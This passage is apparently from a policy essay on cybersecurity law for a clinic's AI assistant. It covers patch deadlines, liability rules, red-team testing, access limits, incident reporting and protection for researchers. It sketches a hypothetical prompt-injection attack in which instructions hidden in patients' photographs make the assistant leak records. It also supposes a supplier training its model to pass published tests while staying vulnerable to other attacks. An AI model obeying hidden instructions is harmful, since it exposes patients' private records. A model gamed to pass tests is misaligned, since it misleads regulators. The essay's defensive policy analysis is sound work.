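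An expiry date forces a legislature to reconsider a rule, but a useful rule may lapse for unrelated reasons. A 2015 federal law protected companies from lawsuits when they shared information about attacks. It expired on 30 September 2025 during a dispute over the government's budget, and Congress revived it six weeks later, but only until the end of January. Expiry dates therefore seem better suited to safe harbours than to duties. If a safe harbour lapses, the clinic still has to provide reasonable security and patients regain their full claims, whereas a lapsed duty could leave patients with no protection.

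### Deadlines for installing patches

CISA sets deadlines for civilian federal agencies to fix the flaws on its public list of exploited vulnerabilities. Under an order from 2021, agencies usually had two or three weeks. SecurityWeek reports that the order did not penalise those that missed the deadline. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) replaced it with Binding Operational Directive 26-04, under which the deadline depends on four questions:

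1. Can outsiders reach the machine from the internet?
2. Is the flaw on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities?
3. Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
4. Would the attack give total control of the machine?

If all four answers are yes, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check whether intruders have already got in. Many less dangerous flaws can wait for the next major upgrade. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency, 1 per cent of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60 per cent could wait. CISA hopes agencies will use the time they save on minor flaws to fix the urgent ones.

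According to the law blog Inside Privacy, an agency can change its deadline by reducing the danger, for example by taking a machine off the internet. This is sensible because it rewards quick protective steps when a patch is risky to install or doesn't exist yet.

In October, CISA gave agencies three days to fix the PHP flaws, although DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, reported that the extent of successful attacks was unclear. Agencies have until 7 December to meet all of the new timelines, and FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for government use, requires suppliers to adopt matching rules by the same date. Rosanes (2026), in *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise*, suggests that insurers may also use the three-day limit as a benchmark. A deadline written for federal agencies could therefore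 become the standard expected of private firms, even without a new law.

Setting a deadline doesn't give organisations more staff to meet it. Verizon's yearly study of more than 13,000 organisations found that they had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38 per cent, according to CyberScoop. The median time to finish a fix rose from 32 to 43 days. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that these figures predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, so organisations were already falling behind. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list, wrote on LinkedIn that he doubted more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline.

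If a law gave every firm three days to patch a flaw, most would probably break it, and a safe harbour that required meeting the deadline would protect almost nobody. Installing updates in haste is also risky, as hospitals learned from CrowdStrike's faulty update. Because CISA lists a flaw only after somebody has exploited it, even an agency that meets every deadline may patch too late. A three-day duty makes most sense for suppliers that host software for many customers, since one team could then meet the deadline for hundreds of clinics.

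### One new attack under four rules

Suppose a researcher discovers that the clinic's assistant obeys instructions hidden in photographs that patients attach to their messages. The clinic's filter checks only text. The clinic could prevent leaks by switching on a setting that limits the assistant to the sender's own record, but it never does. Events unfold as follows:

- Day 0: the researcher publishes the discovery.
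- Day 2: the supplier writes to the clinic and explains the setting.
- Day 4: attackers start using the method against clinics.
- Day 16: the clinic has had two weeks to change the setting, which a court might consider a reasonable time.
- Day 180: the publisher of a security framework adds the limit on access.
- Day 545: the framework's one-year grace period ends.

An attacker eventually steals the records of 400 of the clinic's patients, who lose about $200,000 in total. The table shows who would probably bear that loss, depending on the day of the theft. Each of the first three rules gives the clinic a complete defence if it complies. The fourth makes the clinic pay whenever a record reaches someone with no right to it.

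| Rule | Theft on day 4 | Theft on day 30 | Theft on day 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of measures | Patients | Patients | Patients |
| Current framework, with a year's grace | Patients | Patients | Clinic |
| Duty to act on known threats | Patients | Clinic | Clinic |
| Required result | Clinic | Clinic | Clinic |

Under the second and third rules, patients must still prove negligence even if a clinic loses its legal defence, although an ignored warning letter would help them a great deal.

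Under the fixed list, the clinic never has a legal reason to change the setting. Under the framework rule, it keeps its legal defence for 541 days after the attacks begin. The duty to act on known threats, which resembles a condition in Utah's law, cuts this to 12 days.

However, that duty depends on the supplier's letter. If customers can lose their legal protection after any warning, suppliers have a reason to warn them about everything, and the clinic's part-time contractor couldn't read hundreds of letters. A public list like CISA's could identify the warnings that matter. But CISA lists only specific flaws with a clear remedy, and a model's general tendency to follow hidden instructions is not that kind of flaw. A regulator could keep a separate list of attacks on AI systems, with a setting or restriction that limits the harm from each one.

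Only the fourth rule protects the patients on day 4. It may seem harsh on a clinic that had two days' warning, but the clinic, unlike its patients, could have bought insurance or negotiated a contract that made the supplier share the cost. A clinic with little money might go bankrupt before paying its patients, so the rule would probably need compulsory insurance. Some clinics would also stop using AI assistants, including some whose patients benefit from faster replies.

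For an attack like this one, I think the duty to act on known threats is the best of the three rules that offer a defence, because it gives the clinic a clear task and enough time to do it. Patients would still bear the losses from attacks that nobody had warned the clinic about, so limits on access and partial compensation matter too.

### Testing AI systems with adaptive attackers

A law could require the clinic's AI assistant to pass a security test before it handles patients' records. Testing every supplier's system against the same fixed set of attacks would be cheap and consistent, but Nasr and colleagues showed that passing such a test is little evidence that a system can withstand attackers who adapt.

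European financial law already requires more realistic tests. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers selected by regulators to have skilled testers attack their live systems at least every three years. The testers base these attacks on the threats each firm faces.

Realistic tests are harder to compare, because one firm may hire a skilled tester and another a lenient one. Firms can also design products around a test. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI supplier could do something less blatant by training its model to resist the published attacks while leaving it vulnerable to others.

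An assistant can pass an honest test and still be vulnerable. If a tester makes 300 independent attempts to fool it and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. At that rate, an attacker with 200 tries would have an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), and a cleverer attacker might do better. Regulators could therefore require suppliers to fix what testers find and publish how much effort went into testing, without giving suppliers legal protection for passing.

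### Limiting what a deceived assistant can reach

Lawmakers can limit access without predicting the next attack. HIPAA's Privacy Rule already requires clinics to identify which staff need which kinds of information and to restrict their access accordingly. Lawmakers could extend this to AI systems by letting an assistant open only the records an outsider has a right to see while it reads text from that outsider.

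An inspector could check this without expertise in language models. The inspector would create a fictional patient, take control of the assistant's requests, and see whether the records system blocks the release of that patient's file to someone else. A clinic could meet the rule with ordinary access controls.

The main objection is that the rule would block useful work. A nurse might ask the assistant to read every patient's file and find the patients who need a vaccine. Some files contain letters from outsiders, any of which could carry a hidden instruction. The clinic could allow this task if the assistant returned only a list of patient numbers to the nurse and couldn't send messages. Lawmakers would need to allow for such designs. The rule could also become an unnecessary burden if somebody invents a model that reliably keeps instructions and data apart, so a review date might be worth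 the risk for this duty.

### Reporting incidents

Regulators can't respond to new attacks they don't hear about. When a breach affects fewer than 500 people, HIPAA gives a clinic until 60 days after the end of the calendar year to tell HHS, so HHS might not hear about a January leak for some 14 months. If one hidden instruction exposed a single patient at each of 300 clinics, HHS could take more than a year to notice the pattern. The EU requires a warning within 24 hours when a product is exploited, but that rule applies to manufacturers.

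Firms have good reason to report as little as they can, since anything they disclose may help someone sue them. Aviation has partly overcome this problem. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others. The US aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person who committed it reported it to NASA within ten days.

A similar scheme could cover near misses. If a clinician deletes a draft that contains another patient's test results, no patient has been harmed, but other clinics would benefit from knowing what happened. The clinic might report it if nobody could use the report as evidence in court. This protection would be harder to justify for leaks that did reach someone, because patients may need the evidence.

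### Protecting researchers who test AI systems

Outsiders find many of these weaknesses first, and they may break the law by looking for them. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. This policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing.

A company can also close the account of a researcher who tests its AI model. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a legal exemption for testing generative AI, partly because the main obstacle was companies' control over their services rather than copyright law. That year Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts.

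Portugal went further in 2025 by exempting good-faith researchers from punishment under its cybercrime law. They must do no more than necessary, immediately report what they find and, within ten days of the repair, delete any data they obtained. The law doesn't protect researchers who use social engineering, which normally means deceiving people. It is unclear whether a court would count a message that deceives an AI model as social engineering.

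Legal protection could also encourage more reports than anyone can handle. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes backlogs that have forced some programmes for reporting vulnerabilities to close, including one for cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool. A law could protect only researchers who provide a working demonstration, which would exclude most of the false reports that AI produces. Testing a clinic's live systems also puts patients at risk, so protection might require researchers to use fictional records and stop as soon as they see a real one.

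### Capping damages without giving immunity

Firms fear, with some reason, that one mistake could ruin them. In 2011 a thief stole a computer with records on more than 4 million patients from Sutter Health, a Californian hospital group. State law allows $1,000 for each patient whose records a provider negligently releases, even if the patient suffered no harm, so the group faced claims of about $4 billion. In 2014 an appeals court rejected the case because nobody had alleged that a stranger had looked at the records, and the patients received nothing from it.

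International air travel has a rule between these extremes. Under the Montreal Convention, an airline must pay for a passenger's proven losses from an accident up to a limit, now roughly $200,000, even if it wasn't at fault. It doesn't have to pay more than that if it proves it wasn't negligent.

A data breach law could work similarly. The clinic would always pay each patient's proven losses up to $2,000, and a good security programme would protect it from liability above that amount. Suppose 398 of the 400 patients in the earlier example lose $250 each and the other two lose $50,000 each because their employers dismiss them. The clinic would pay $103,500 of the $199,500 total, compared with nothing under a complete defence.

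But the two patients who lost their jobs would recover only $4,000 of their $100,000. A limit per person is hardest on those who lose the most. A limit on the total paid per breach would treat them better. If the clinic had to pay up to $103,500, shared in proportion to losses, each of the two would receive about $26,000, and the other patients would get about half of their $250. Firms would still know their maximum cost in advance, and insurers could price it.

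### If some products can be made nearly free of flaws

Laws that require only reasonable security forgive some flaws because nobody could have found them all at an acceptable cost. If Mozilla is right, that excuse will weaken for some products, and the law could hold their makers to a stricter standard.

For products sold from 9 December 2026, the EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for certain harm from defects, even if they weren't negligent. A manufacturer can usually defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. As AI gets better at finding flaws, fewer manufacturers will be able to use this defence, without any change to the law. The directive covers injury, property damage and some loss of data, but not a leak of private information by itself. It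 also excludes free software that volunteers develop outside any business.

A legislature that wanted to protect privacy could create similar liability for leaks. It might begin with classes of flaw that engineers know how to eliminate, such as SQL injection, and add flaws that a standard AI search would have found before release. The supplier would pay for harm from those flaws whether or not it had run the search, because some suppliers would avoid looking if the law punished only those that knew about a flaw. A customer that unreasonably refused to install an available patch could bear part of the loss.

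Small suppliers might struggle to pay for the search or insurance, and some would leave the market. Lawmakers could also misjudge which products are ready. They could reduce that risk by applying the stricter rule only after repeated, comparable searches of a product had found fewer and fewer serious flaws. Firefox might not qualify yet, because the pace of its fixes had hardly slowed by October. The clinic's records software might qualify in time, but the language model behind the assistant probably wouldn't, because its supplier has no patch that reliably stops people from fooling it.
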